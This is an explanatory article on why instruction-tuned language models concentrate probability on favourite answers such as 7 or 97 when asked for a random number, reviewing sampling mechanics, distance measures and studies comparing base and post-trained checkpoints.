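# How base and instruction-tuned language models distribute probability when asked for a random answer

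## What is measured when a model is asked for a random number

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. People sometimes ask these models to pick a number between 1 and 10, flip a coin or break a tie. Some researchers study such requests because they show how the model distributes probability. Developers often release a model in two versions, a base version and an instruction-tuned version that has been further trained to follow instructions. When researchers ask both for a random number, the base version usually spreads its probability over many numbers, while the instruction-tuned version puts much of it, sometimes nearly all, on a single number. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and judging between them requires knowing exactly what the experiments measure.

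### From prompt to reply

A language model works in tokens: words, fragments of words, digits, punctuation marks. Once it has processed a prompt, it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all, so the probabilities come out positive and add up to 1. Software usually brings in one more number, the temperature T, and divides every logit by it first. For a token i with logit z_i, the formula that Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give is

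p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The denominator is the same for every token, so p(i) is simply proportional to exp(z_i / T).

Sampling at T = 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Other temperatures change the ratio between two answers' probabilities, which depends only on the gap between their logits (in nats, the unit of the natural logarithm). Suppose a model puts 0.94 on the number 3 and 0.015 on each of 1, 2, 4 and 5. The ratio of 3 to any other number is about 63 to 1, a gap of 4.14 nats. At T = 2 the gap halves, the ratio drops to about 8 to 1, and the probability of 3 falls to 0.66. At T = 0.5 the gap doubles and the probability of 3 rises to 0.999. At T = 0, by convention, the software takes the most likely token. This calculation covers only five numbers, and in a real model a higher temperature also raises the probability of tokens that are not permitted answers.

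A fixed prompt with no conversation before it gives one probability distribution, and *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) bases its method of measurement on this fact. Running the same model on the same prompt again gives the same probabilities, apart from rounding. Chance enters only when the sampler, a separate piece of software, draws one token according to those probabilities. The software then appends the token to the text, and the process repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end. A short number is often a single token, so one draw may determine the answer.

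*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) points out that it is fair to ask a deterministic network for a random number, because the sampler supplies the randomness and the network only has to supply the right probabilities. If a model gave a probability of 0.2 to each of the numbers 1 to 5, an ordinary sampler would be equally likely to return any of them. When the replies are uneven at T = 1 with no tokens excluded from sampling, the cause is the network's probabilities.

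However, samplers often discard unlikely tokens. The most common method is top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues proposed as nucleus sampling. They had noticed that a model's vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together get drawn often enough to make a text incoherent. Top-p sampling ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p, and rescales those probabilities to add up to 1. This is sensible for stories, but it can distort a random choice. If p is 0.9, the model that puts 0.94 on the number 3 will return 3 every time, because 3 alone reaches the threshold, even though the model gave the other numbers a combined probability of 0.06. A flatter distribution can stay unchanged at the same setting if it takes all five numbers to reach 0.9.

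### Base and tuned checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's parameters at some stage of training. A base checkpoint is saved at the end of pretraining, when the model has learned only to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. It continues the text in the prompt, and whether the continuation is an answer is partly luck. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models continue the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, produced the name George W. Bush and then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through post-training, answered in two sentences about Bush and his terms of office.

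Post-training is everything developers do after pretraining to shape how a model answers, and it produces an instruction-tuned checkpoint. It changes the model's parameters but normally not its architecture. For example, the InstructGPT models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) have the same architecture as the GPT-3 models they came from. Comparing a base checkpoint with the instruction-tuned checkpoint made from it is therefore a fairly clean before-and-after comparison.

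Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token training on example replies that the developers want the model to reproduce. According to Lambert, this stage teaches the model the question-and-answer format and provides the basis for following instructions.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of replies, and developers use those choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score replies by how much people would like them. The language model then generates replies, and training adjusts it towards higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

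Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) in *Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO uses the same kind of paired choices but needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. It raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a fixed copy of the starting model.

Developers tend to use these methods in sequence. *Tulu 3* (2024) applies SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers whose correctness can be checked automatically. If a developer publishes the checkpoint from each stage, researchers can ask each one for a random number and see how the probabilities change from stage to stage.

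The people who designed preference training knew that it might make a model's answers less varied. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the drift penalty in RLHF. It keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety, so that the model does not collapse onto a single high-reward answer. How well the penalty preserves variety when a model is asked for a random number has to be tested.

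### No single reply can be wrong

Most tests of language models have an answer key. West and Potts (2025) point out in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* that random number generation has none, because the task calls for a distribution of answers. If someone asks for a random number from 1 to 10, both 2 and 7 are acceptable replies. A model that always returned 7 would pass any check of a single reply, and would fail only when someone asked many times in fresh conversations.

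A model's answers to a random request are correct as a set if its distribution matches the requested distribution, meaning the one the prompt asks for. The requested distribution is often uniform, with all permitted answers equally likely, but a prompt can also ask for heads with probability 0.7. Jang and colleagues tested a request for which every reply can be acceptable even if the set is wrong. They asked OpenAI's gpt-4o to return 1 and 5 each half of the time, and never 2, 3 or 4. In 200 separate calls, the model returned 1 every time. Each reply was permitted, but the set did not follow the instruction to return 5 half of the time.

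Each number has to come from a separate call. If a model writes ten random numbers in one reply, each number becomes part of the text that determines the next, and the model can compensate for what it has already written. West and Potts also ran that experiment, but separately from their single-number test.

### Counting replies and reading probabilities

There are two ways to measure the distribution. The first is to ask the model many times and count its answers. West and Potts repeatedly asked each model for one integer, chosen uniformly between 0 and 10, and discarded replies that broke the format until they had 1,500 usable ones. Jang and colleagues made 200 calls per condition. Counting works on any model that accepts a prompt, including commercial models whose parameters are secret, and it measures what a user would receive.

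Estimating probabilities by counting sampled answers has two weaknesses. First, the counts reflect both the model's probabilities and the sampler's changes to them, as in the top-p example, so the experimenter has to control the sampler settings or at least know them. Second, the counts are noisy. An answer with a true probability of 1 in 1,000 will be missing from 200 calls about four times out of five. Noise also inflates the measured distance from uniform, because random variation in the counts looks like unevenness. A perfect random number generator drawing 200 times from 1 to 100 would miss about 13 of the numbers on average.

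The second way is to run the prompt through the model and read the probability of each candidate answer directly, which avoids sampling noise. West and Potts did this when their models played rock-paper-scissors, adding up the probabilities of all tokens that stood for the same move. Ansari did it for whole numbers up to 100, which takes extra care because some numbers can be split into tokens in more than one way and some replies continue past the number.

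Reading probabilities directly requires access to the model's internals or an interface that reports them. For gpt-4o, Jang and colleagues read the 20 most likely tokens, which is enough for a choice among five options but not for the full range of 1 to 100. Ansari warns that a mistake in handling tokens gives plausible probabilities with no visible sign of error. Comparing the probabilities with a sample of real replies is the way to catch such a mistake. Each method is useful as a check on the other, but only direct reading can separate the model's contribution from the sampler's.

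### Total variation, entropy and chi-squared

Total variation distance (TV) compares the model's distribution P with the requested distribution Q. It takes the absolute difference in probability for each answer, adds them up and halves the sum:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

TV is the share of probability that would have to move to make the two distributions equal. It is 0 for a perfect match. For a uniform request over N numbers, its maximum is 1 − 1/N, which a model reaches by putting all its probability on one number. The maximum is 0.8 for 1 to 5 and 0.99 for 1 to 100, so a given TV is closer to the maximum for the smaller range.

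Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, without reference to any target:

H(P) = −Σ P(x) ln P(x)

With natural logarithms, the unit is again the nat. Entropy is 0 when one answer has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln N, when all N answers are equally likely. For uniform requests, high entropy and low TV go together. For other requests, a distribution can have the requested entropy and still have a high TV. For example, if the prompt asks for a coin with probability 0.7 of heads, a coin with probability 0.3 of heads has the same entropy as the requested one, but its TV is 0.4.

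The chi-squared statistic works on counts. For each answer it takes the difference between the observed count O and the expected count E, squares it, divides by E, and sums over all answers:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

The table compares the three for a request for a number from 1 to 5. The nearly even and concentrated distributions are invented, and the chi-squared column assumes 200 replies split exactly in proportion to the probabilities.

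| Distribution | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | TV | Entropy (nats) | χ², 200 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (requested) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 1.609 | 0 |
| Nearly even | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 1.592 | 7.2 |
| Concentrated | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.94 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.74 | 0.310 | 684.5 |

In the nearly even case, the differences from 0.20 are 0.04, 0, 0.06, 0.02 and 0.04. They add up to 0.16, and TV is half of that, 0.08. In the concentrated case, the probability of 3 is 0.74 above 0.20 and the other four are each 0.185 below it, so the sum is 1.48 and TV is 0.74. Entropy is easier to picture as the number of equally likely answers that would have the same entropy, which is e raised to the power of the entropy. This is about 4.9 for the nearly even distribution and 1.4 for the concentrated one.

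The concentrated row is close to a real result. When Jang and colleagues asked gpt-4o for a uniformly random number from 1 to 5, it gave the same number in 94.3 percent of the 200 replies, a TV of 0.743 from the uniform distribution.

The effect of noise depends on the range. With 200 draws from 1 to 5, a perfect generator would have an average TV of about 0.06, not far below the nearly even row. With 200 draws from 1 to 100, the average would be about 0.27. Ansari ran the same calculation on two ordinary random number generators and got 0.0040 and 0.0087, but used 200,000 draws from each. A small TV from a few hundred replies could therefore be mostly noise, but a TV of 0.74 on a range of five is far too large to be noise.

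Chi-squared needs the most care of the three, because it grows with the number of replies even if the distribution stays the same. The 7.2 in the nearly even row is below 9.49, the usual 5 percent threshold for five options, so 200 such replies would not show that the model is uneven. With 1,500 replies in the same proportions, the statistic would be 54, well above that threshold. The largest possible value also depends on the number of replies and options. For a number from 1 to 10, gpt-4o returned 7 in 97 percent of 200 calls, and Jang and colleagues report a chi-squared of 1,683 out of a possible 1,800. With the 1,500 replies and eleven options that West and Potts used, the largest possible value is 15,000, so raw chi-squared values from the two experiments cannot be compared.

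## The view that post-training removes a spread the base model had

One explanation of the gap is that a base model can spread its probability over the permitted answers when a prompt asks for a random one, and the post-training that makes it a better assistant destroys that ability. West and Potts argue for this view, concluding that popular post-training methods "erode a range of capabilities present in base models", and they count unpredictability among those capabilities.

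Supporters of this view need to show that the spread shrinks after post-training and that the base model's spread was a response to the request for a random answer. A model that cannot predict which number comes next would also spread its probability evenly, whatever the prompt asked for. Training such a model to answer properly might narrow its distribution without destroying any skill.

### An early comparison by Janus

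*Mysteries of mode collapse* (Janus, 2022), a post by a pseudonymous researcher, made an early case for the view. Janus compared davinci, OpenAI's original GPT-3 base model, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, apparently by a method other than RLHF.

The tuned model gave much the same reply to a question every time, even at a temperature of 1. Asked whether bugs are real, it kept answering that there is no one answer, often with more than 99 percent of its probability on a single next token. Janus called this drastic bias towards particular replies "mode collapse". OpenAI might have trained the model to give a cautious stock answer to questions like the one about bugs. Random numbers made a better test because OpenAI had no obvious reason to reward a preference for one number over another.

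The main prompt asked for a random integer between 0 and 100 and then supplied the start of the answer, "Ok, the integer is". Ian McKenzie, a collaborator, plotted the probability that each model gave to every number in the range. The distribution from davinci was fairly flat, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 had a much stronger preference for 97.

Janus then varied the prompt's wording. Small changes had almost no effect on davinci. With text-davinci-002, they usually left the most likely number unchanged but could reorder the others. An entirely different prompt often changed the most likely number, which was usually 97, 33 or 42. Its probability ranged from roughly 10 to 70 percent, compared with just under 1 percent for each number in a uniform distribution over 0 to 100.

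The two models also seemed to rank the numbers in unrelated orders, except that 42 often came first in both. If this is right, tuning replaced the base model's mild preferences with new ones. The evidence is weak, though, because Janus judged the orders from the plots without reporting a correlation, and thought that davinci was probably not the exact model OpenAI had used to make text-davinci-002.

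### Why pretraining should produce a spread

The way developers pretrain a model gives a reason to expect a spread from it. At each step the model's penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If token x follows a certain text with frequency q(x), the average penalty is

L = −Σ q(x) ln p(x)

The average penalty is smallest when p(x) = q(x) for every token. Suppose 7 follows a certain request 30 percent of the time, and consider only whether the number is 7 or something else. A model that gives 7 a probability of 0.3 has an average penalty of 0.61 nats, while one that gives it 0.9 has an average penalty of 1.64 nats.

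Janus described this in terms of entropy, saying that the pretraining objective favours a model whose entropy is as high as it can be while still fitting the data. Pretraining would reward a probability of 70 percent on 97 only if 97 followed such prompts about 70 percent of the time. Preference training instead compares or scores individual replies, and a reply of 97 can do as well as any other, so the score does not encourage varied answers. In RLHF, keeping the answers varied depends on the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

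Janus also described a base model as a kind of simulator. A prompt settles some facts and leaves others open, and repeated sampling gives different continuations that all fit the prompt. The tuned model gave tiny probabilities to most of the continuations that would have fit. On this account, collapse also destroys information, because the base model's probabilities record how likely each continuation is as well as which one is most likely. If training raises one continuation to 70 percent and lowers the others, the others may stay in the same order, but restoring their old probabilities would require knowing what they should be.

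The argument from pretraining implies a spread of answers, but not a uniform one. People who make up random numbers have favourites, and a good predictor of human text should reproduce them. Janus recognised that the prompt did not specify how the person answering had come up with the number, so it was unclear how random the correct prediction should be. A tuned model with a strong favourite might therefore be imitating a person well.

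To rule this out, Janus wrote prompts in which the number came from a fair die and the person answering only reported the result. The correct prediction for a fair die is uniform, regardless of which numbers people prefer. The tuned model still favoured one number, now the highest, as if the die were weighted or the reporter dishonest. The control is good but not conclusive, because people also invent die rolls when they write stories, and those rolls may not be uniform either.

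When the prompt said explicitly that the number should be random, not just between 0 and 100, davinci's distribution became more random. This suggests that its spread was an ability, since mere uncertainty about the next number would not explain the change. However, text-davinci-002's distribution also became more random, so that model was still somewhat sensitive to the request. With a prompt that imitated a Python session, its distribution was even flatter than davinci's. These results fit a partial or prompt-dependent loss of the ability better than complete removal.

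### Five versions of Llama 3.1

West and Potts compared one base model, Meta's Llama 3.1, with four versions tuned from it, so there was no doubt about which base model each tuned model came from. They used all five in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Three of the tuned versions come from the Tulu 3 recipe, and the fourth is Meta's own release. Meta's recipe includes rejection sampling, in which developers generate several replies to a prompt and keep the best for further training.

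| Version | Training added to the base model | Distance from uniform for single numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Base | None | Smallest |
| Tulu-SFT | SFT | Smallest of the tuned versions |
| Tulu-DPO | SFT, then DPO | In between |
| Tulu-Full | SFT, DPO, then reinforcement learning | In between |
| Llama-Instruct | SFT, DPO and rejection sampling | Largest |

The basic prompt was "Generate a random integer, uniformly between 0 and 10 (inclusive)." Each tuned model received it in its own chat format, and the base model received it as plain text, possibly with slightly different wording. For comparison, West and Potts drew numbers with Python's random number generator. With eleven options, even a perfect generator would have an average chi-squared of 10.

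The base models' histograms were clearly less uniform than the Python sample's but much flatter than those of the tuned models, whose chi-squared values were "roughly an order of magnitude worse (or more)". The tuned models consistently returned 7 more often than any other number, and Llama-Instruct returned it most of the time. The base models also returned 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin.

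A tenfold difference in chi-squared exaggerates how much two distributions differ in unevenness, because the statistic squares each deviation. If two hypothetical models each give 1,500 replies, one returning 7 in 20 percent of them and the other in 60 percent, with the rest split evenly, their chi-squared values are 216 and 4,704, a ratio of about 22. Their total variation distances from uniform are 0.11 and 0.51, a ratio of less than 5. When two distributions are uneven in the same pattern, ten times the chi-squared means about 3.2 times the total variation distance. That is still a large difference, and with 1,500 replies per model it is far too large to be noise.

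The 70B models were further from uniform than the 8B models in every version, including the base. West and Potts found this surprising, since larger models usually perform better. Because the base models had no post-training, something else must also be able to make a model less uniform. Size may not be the whole reason, because the models also ran at different precisions. The researchers ran the 8B models at full precision but used FP8, a format that stores each number in eight bits, to fit the 70B models on their hardware.

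West and Potts think the loss may reflect a fundamental trade-off with the abilities that post-training improves. In their comparison, models with higher scores on a popular benchmark leaderboard tended to do worse on tasks that require unpredictability. They point out that base models also did best in two games and wrote the most original poems. But the ten models are all versions of Llama 3.1, with the base versions at one end of the comparison, so the correlation may largely reflect the difference between base and tuned models. It cannot show that a developer has to give up one ability to gain the other.

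Testing a single model family also limits how far the main result generalizes. The four tuned versions share their pretraining and come from only two tuning recipes, so the preference for 7 could depend on Meta's pretraining data, and the size of the effect could depend on the recipes. More replies from the same models would not settle either question.

Counting replies also cannot always show whether training has suppressed an answer or lost it. Very unlikely answers may never turn up in 1,500 replies, so an empty bar in a histogram could mean suppression, where the model still ranks that number sensibly among unlikely answers, or loss, where training has wiped out any useful information about it.

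When asked for a uniformly random number, a base model might give a flat distribution because it followed the word "uniformly", or because it had only weak expectations about the number. Requesting an uneven distribution, such as a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time, would help distinguish these explanations, because weak expectations alone would not produce the requested 70 percent.

### Evidence from other models

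Renda, Hopkins and Carbin (2023), in *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, compared LLaMA-7B, an early base model from Meta, with Alpaca-7B, a version of it fine-tuned on instructions and responses. The prompt introduced a list of uniform random numbers between 0 and 1 and included up to ten examples. The researchers calculated the exact probability that each model would continue with each two-digit decimal from 0.00 to 0.99. They grouped these probabilities by first decimal digit and measured the total variation distance from uniform, considering only valid continuations.

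Alpaca gave more probability to valid numbers than LLaMA did, but spread it less evenly. Its distribution also changed more when the example numbers in the prompt changed. The researchers found the same pattern when they asked for sentences from a small artificial grammar with stated probabilities. Tuning had made the model more likely to give an acceptable answer but worse at matching the right distribution. The error measure left out invalid continuations, so the base model could not gain an advantage by producing text that was not a number.

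This result supports the view, but Janus's argument about rewards does not cover it. Alpaca was tuned to imitate example responses, so a model can move away from uniform without any preference training. Renda and colleagues linked their result to OpenAI's finding that post-training made GPT-4 less well calibrated on multiple-choice exam questions, meaning its probabilities became a worse guide to how often its answers were right. If the two effects have the same cause, the problem is not limited to random numbers. But Renda and colleagues tested only one small tuned model, so their experiment cannot establish how common the effect is.

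Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024), in *How Random is Random?*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 to flip a coin. West and Potts cite this work among studies that observed an effect of post-training on randomness, but it tested only tuned models. Llama 3 never returned tails in 660 flips at temperatures from 0 to 1. Temperatures below 1 sharpen the distribution, but the 60 flips at T = 1 were also all heads, which suggests that the probability of tails was below about 5 percent. GPT-3.5 was less biased, with 75 percent heads at T = 1 when the prompt was "Flip a coin." Only a comparison with the base models could show how much of the bias came from tuning.

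Jang and colleagues tested more tuned models and more kinds of request. When they asked gpt-4o for a random integer from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78 percent of calls. It returned heads in 85 percent of coin flips and G in 47 percent of requests for a random letter. For integers from 1 to 100, the most common answers from five other families of tuned models were 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1, so strong concentration is not limited to Llama or to the number 7.

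Jang and colleagues also told gpt-4o not to pick 42, and it returned 37 in 52 percent of calls. The remaining numbers rose from 22 percent of calls to 48, but the distribution was still far from uniform. If post-training had only placed one stock answer over an otherwise intact spread, forbidding that answer should have uncovered the spread. The paper does not report how the base versions of these models answered, so its results show how narrow the tuned distributions are but not what they were like before tuning.

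Ansari compared base models with their tuned versions on a larger scale and read the probabilities directly. In all 15 usable pairs, the tuned model's distribution was less uniform than the base model's. The most probable number between 1 and 10 was 7 in 28 of 33 combinations of tuned model and test condition, which matches what West and Potts found in Llama 3.1.

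## The view that the prompt and the choice of models explain the gap

Some researchers doubt that post-training alone explains why tuned models favour one number. The early comparisons used a handful of prompts, and nobody outside OpenAI knew exactly how it had trained the models. These researchers argue that the gap can shrink or reverse when the prompt or the models change.

### A tuned model that did not favour 97

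While working at the AI safety company Conjecture, Janus found that text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97 as a random integer. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a March 2023 post by Conjecture researchers, compared that model with two other OpenAI models, the base model code-davinci-002 and the newer text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. Each of the five prompts stopped just before the number.

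| Prompt | Origin |
|---|---|
| A request for a random integer between 0 and 100, and an answer that begins "Ok, the integer is" | Janus |
| A conversation in which a friendly AI assistant is about to reveal an integer between 0 and 100 | Janus |
| A request for a number "uniformly at random" between 1 and 100, and the start of an answer | New |
| A Python session that prints a random integer from 1 to 100 | New |
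| A command-line session that shuffles the numbers 1 to 100 and prints one | New |

On the first prompt, text-davinci-003 did not concentrate its probability on 97. On the third, the base model had the lowest entropy of the three models, the opposite of what Janus had found. Across the other four prompts, the researchers saw no consistent tendency for the base model to have higher entropy than the tuned models.

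The researchers later acknowledged that the result on the third prompt is weaker than it looks, because text-davinci-002 apparently did not reply with a number in the range. The entropy figures are also hard to interpret. OpenAI's interface did not report a probability for every token, so the researchers drew error bars to show how much entropy the missing tokens could add. For example, if a model gives 97 a probability of 0.9, the entropy is 0.33 nats when the other 0.1 is all on one token, but 1.41 nats when it is spread evenly over 50,000 tokens. Most of those tokens are not numbers, so the extra entropy does not make the model any better at choosing a number.

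The prompt may have affected the results for text-davinci-003. In an informal test with a prompt about rolling a six-sided die, it gave almost no probability to the numbers 1 to 6 and a lot to placeholders such as "X", while text-davinci-002 gave more than 73 percent to 6. The lack of a favourite number is therefore good evidence of an even spread only if the model is giving numbers.

A commenter on the post objected instead that next-token entropy can miss sameness across whole texts. The commenter cited an anecdote from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, about a model that OpenAI had accidentally trained too hard to write positive text. Whatever the prompt, its stories ended up at a wedding party. Such a model could spread probability over many possible next words and still reach the same scene every time. The post's author had tried to measure similarity between whole replies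 with an embedding model, which represents texts as points in space, but gave up because it placed similar replies far apart.

This objection matters little for a single random number, because the reply is so short, but it does matter for the post's title, which is a claim about RLHF in general.

The one fairly solid result is that a model trained with RLHF did not concentrate its probability on 97 when given the prompt that made the effect famous. All of these models date from 2022 or earlier, and OpenAI has replaced them several times since, so the result is weak evidence of how strongly current models concentrate probability.

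### Which base model to compare with

The Conjecture researchers first used davinci as their base model. They redid the comparison after commenters told them that both tuned models came from code-davinci-002. Most of their observations held up. The exception was that davinci had by far the lowest entropy of the three models on some prompts, whereas code-davinci-002 never did. Part of the evidence against Janus had therefore come from using the wrong base model.

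Janus's comparison had the same flaw. But according to a footnote in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, code-davinci-002 usually gave random numbers much the same probabilities as davinci did, and its order of preference also looked unrelated to that of text-davinci-002. If so, the contrast between a base model with fairly flat probabilities and a tuned model with a favourite number still holds when code-davinci-002 replaces davinci.

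The two tuned models may also differ in more than their training method. OpenAI said it generally used the best datasets available when it trained each one, so text-davinci-003 could have seen different data. Soon after the Conjecture post appeared, OpenAI moved to withdraw access to code-davinci-002, which made the comparison hard for outsiders to repeat.

### How OpenAI trained text-davinci-002

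Janus originally blamed RLHF for mode collapse in the post's title. In November 2022, Janus published a correction after several credible sources said that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. OpenAI had then described the method only as "similar but slightly different". It later explained that it had fine-tuned the model on human-written answers and on model replies that human raters had given 7 out of 7 for overall quality. This is supervised fine-tuning, although human preferences still influenced which replies went into the training data.

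The correction weakened the popular view that RLHF causes collapse. The model used as the standard example had not been trained with RLHF, and the next model, which had, did not show the same collapse.

The Conjecture researchers also gave a reason why RLHF might do less damage. Its drift penalty usually depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a tuned distribution P and a starting distribution Q, it is

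KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

If the divergence is small, the entropy cannot have changed very much. Ordinary fine-tuning usually has no penalty on divergence, so nothing directly limits how far it can narrow the distribution. The researchers added that they had written the mathematical argument quickly and that its bounds might be too loose to matter in practice.

RLHF's penalty for diverging from the starting model is probably too weak to prevent a collapse onto one number. If the starting model is uniform over the 101 integers from 0 to 100 and the tuned model puts all its probability on 97, the divergence is ln 101, or about 4.6 nats. RLHF averages the penalty over all the training prompts, and few of those are likely to ask for a random number, so a complete collapse on those prompts would barely change the average. The RLHF method that OpenAI had published also starts from a model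 that has already had supervised fine-tuning. If that model already gives one number a high probability, the penalty helps to preserve that preference.

Text-davinci-002 may also have acquired its preferred answers from other models. The highly rated replies in its training data came from a mix of earlier trained models, probably with very few from base models. If RLHF had already narrowed the range of answers some of those models gave, fine-tuning on their replies could have reproduced the narrowing. The Conjecture researchers thought this unlikely because text-davinci-003 showed that RLHF models need not collapse. But OpenAI released text-davinci-003 later, so it is weak evidence about the models that supplied the earlier data.

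For random numbers, the correction mainly changes which stage of training might be responsible. Fine-tuning on highly rated replies is still post-training, so text-davinci-002 is still a post-trained model with a much narrower distribution than a base model, but it isn't evidence about RLHF in particular.

### The GPT-4 concession

The researchers added a concession to their post after OpenAI released the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI had tested GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, before and after post-training. For each question, it recorded the probability that the model gave to each of the options A, B, C and D. It then grouped the options by probability and checked how often those in each group were correct. In a well-calibrated model, about 70 percent of the options given a probability of 0.7 are correct.

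The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between probability and accuracy weighted by group size, rose from 0.007 for the pretrained model to 0.074 after post-training. The Conjecture researchers accepted this as a case in which RLHF had lowered entropy. They still held the narrower position that the effect was less clear-cut than many people believed, and that they knew of no strong argument for why RLHF should cause more collapse than fine-tuning.

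The MMLU result makes it more plausible that post-training distorts probabilities in general, but it does not measure how GPT-4 responds to a request for a random number. Ansari treats such a request as a calibration question, arguing that a model with no reason to prefer any option should spread its probability across all of them. A well-calibrated model that knew nothing about an exam question would likewise give each option about 0.25. But most of the MMLU score comes from questions on which the model does know something, and the error figure alone does not show whether the model was overconfident or underconfident.

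*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) may supply the missing argument, at least for DPO. It compares three versions of the open model Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was badly calibrated, and the other two were better. The paper's proposed explanation is that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning use a proper loss, a penalty that is smallest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies in its training data, and DPO does not.

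This is one family of models, and the explanation does not cover text-davinci-002. If most of the random numbers in the fine-tuning data are 97, training with a proper loss will make the model favour 97.

### The same model in a Python session and in a chat

The best evidence that the prompt matters comes from Janus's own experiments. When the prompt imitated a Python session, text-davinci-002 gave a fairly flat distribution, though not as flat as code-davinci-002's. When Janus put the code inside a chat, the distribution was much less flat.

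The model was the same in both cases, so the change of prompt must explain the difference, and post-training had not removed the model's ability to produce a fairly flat distribution over numbers. Janus also noticed that collapse was especially likely when a prompt looked like an instruction or a question with an answer, which is probably the kind of text the model saw most during tuning. Post-training may have taught the model how an assistant replies without changing much of what it does with other kinds of text. If so, an experimenter who sends a chat request to the tuned model and plain text to the base model is comparing two kinds of writing as well as two models.

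The format of the prompt does not fully predict when collapse happens, though. The Conjecture researchers reworked their Python and command-line prompts to look more like questions and answers, but their early attempts did not produce collapse. A flat distribution in a Python session also does not explain why base and tuned models differ so much on an ordinary question, which is how most people would ask for a number.

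*The Base Model Lens*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues more generally that tuned models keep some abilities from pretraining that they do not use by default, and that the right prompt can bring them out. Random numbers are one of its examples. A direct request for a number between 1 and 10 gives a very uneven distribution, but the internet contains long lists of uniformly random numbers, and a model trained on them should have learned to predict them well.

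The post proposes a test in which the user asks the model for 100 uniformly random digits and also writes the start of its reply, "Certainly" and then ten random digits. According to the post, the model's distribution for the next digit will be much better than for a direct request. But the post names no model and gives no measurements, so the example illustrates the idea and is weak evidence for it.

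The test also changes the task. After ten digits, the model can continue a visible pattern or avoid digits that have appeared often. It can do neither when asked for a single number in a fresh conversation. A good distribution for the eleventh digit would show that the tuned model can still continue a random list, but not whether it can answer a single request evenly.

### What a base model ought to predict

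Most comparisons score both models by their distance from a uniform distribution, which may not be the right target for a base model. If the prompt suggests that a person is answering, a base model that predicts well should favour the numbers people pick most often.

People can strongly favour one number. Ansari cites an experiment by the psychologists Kubovy and Psotka, who asked 558 passers-by for the first number that came to mind between 0 and 9. Across this experiment and three earlier studies, 28.4 percent of 1,770 people chose 7. A perfect predictor of those answers would give 7 a probability of 0.284 instead of the uniform 0.1, so its total variation distance from uniform would be at least 0.18.

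The prompt usually doesn't indicate whether a person or a computer produced the number. If a base model assigns equal probability to a person and a fair random number generator, its best probability for 7 is 0.5 × 0.284 + 0.5 × 0.1, or about 0.19. A base model that gives every number the same probability might therefore be a poor predictor of text that hasn't learned which numbers are more common.

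This weakens the claim that base models are good at random choice, but it does not justify what tuned models do. gpt-4o returned 7 in 97 percent of calls, more than three times the human share of 28.4 percent. West and Potts observe that the biases of tuned models correspond to common human preferences. If the goal were to match human choices, tuned models would have the right favourite but give it far too much probability. A defender could reply that the human figure describes a group, and that a single person might say 7 every time. That may fairly describe an assistant with one fixed character, but a user who asks for a uniformly random number still doesn't get one.

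For many other requests, developers have good reason to want one consistent answer. If a model assigns an 80 percent probability to a claim, it should reply "probably" every time, rather than "yes" in four conversations out of five and "no" in the fifth. Training a model to express uncertainty through its wording instead of its sampling is useful for these requests. Wording can't do this when a user asks for a random number, because the user wants different answers in different conversations.

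### What a fair test has to hold fixed

Any comparison must use the base model from which the tuned model was trained, which the early OpenAI comparisons could not guarantee. Both models must also be predicting the next token at the same point in the answer. Base models often need worked examples before they answer a question, and such a prompt typically ends where the number belongs, whereas a tuned model in a chat can write other text first. Ansari therefore compares base models with tuned models whose reply already begins with "Answer: ", to separate the effect of post-training from the effect of forcing the model to give a number immediately.

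In an extreme case, Qwen3-0.6B, a small Alibaba model that reasons before it answers, gave a probability of 0.99965 to a marker that opens its reasoning. Its probability of starting with a digit was practically zero, but that doesn't show which digits it would favour.

Invalid replies need separate treatment. Suppose a base model asked for a number from 1 to 5 gives one only 60 percent of the time, but gives each number equally often. Its total variation distance from uniform is 0 among valid answers, but 0.4 if invalid replies count as errors. A tuned model that always gives a valid number and has a distance of 0.3 is farther from uniform than the base model by the first measure but closer by the second.

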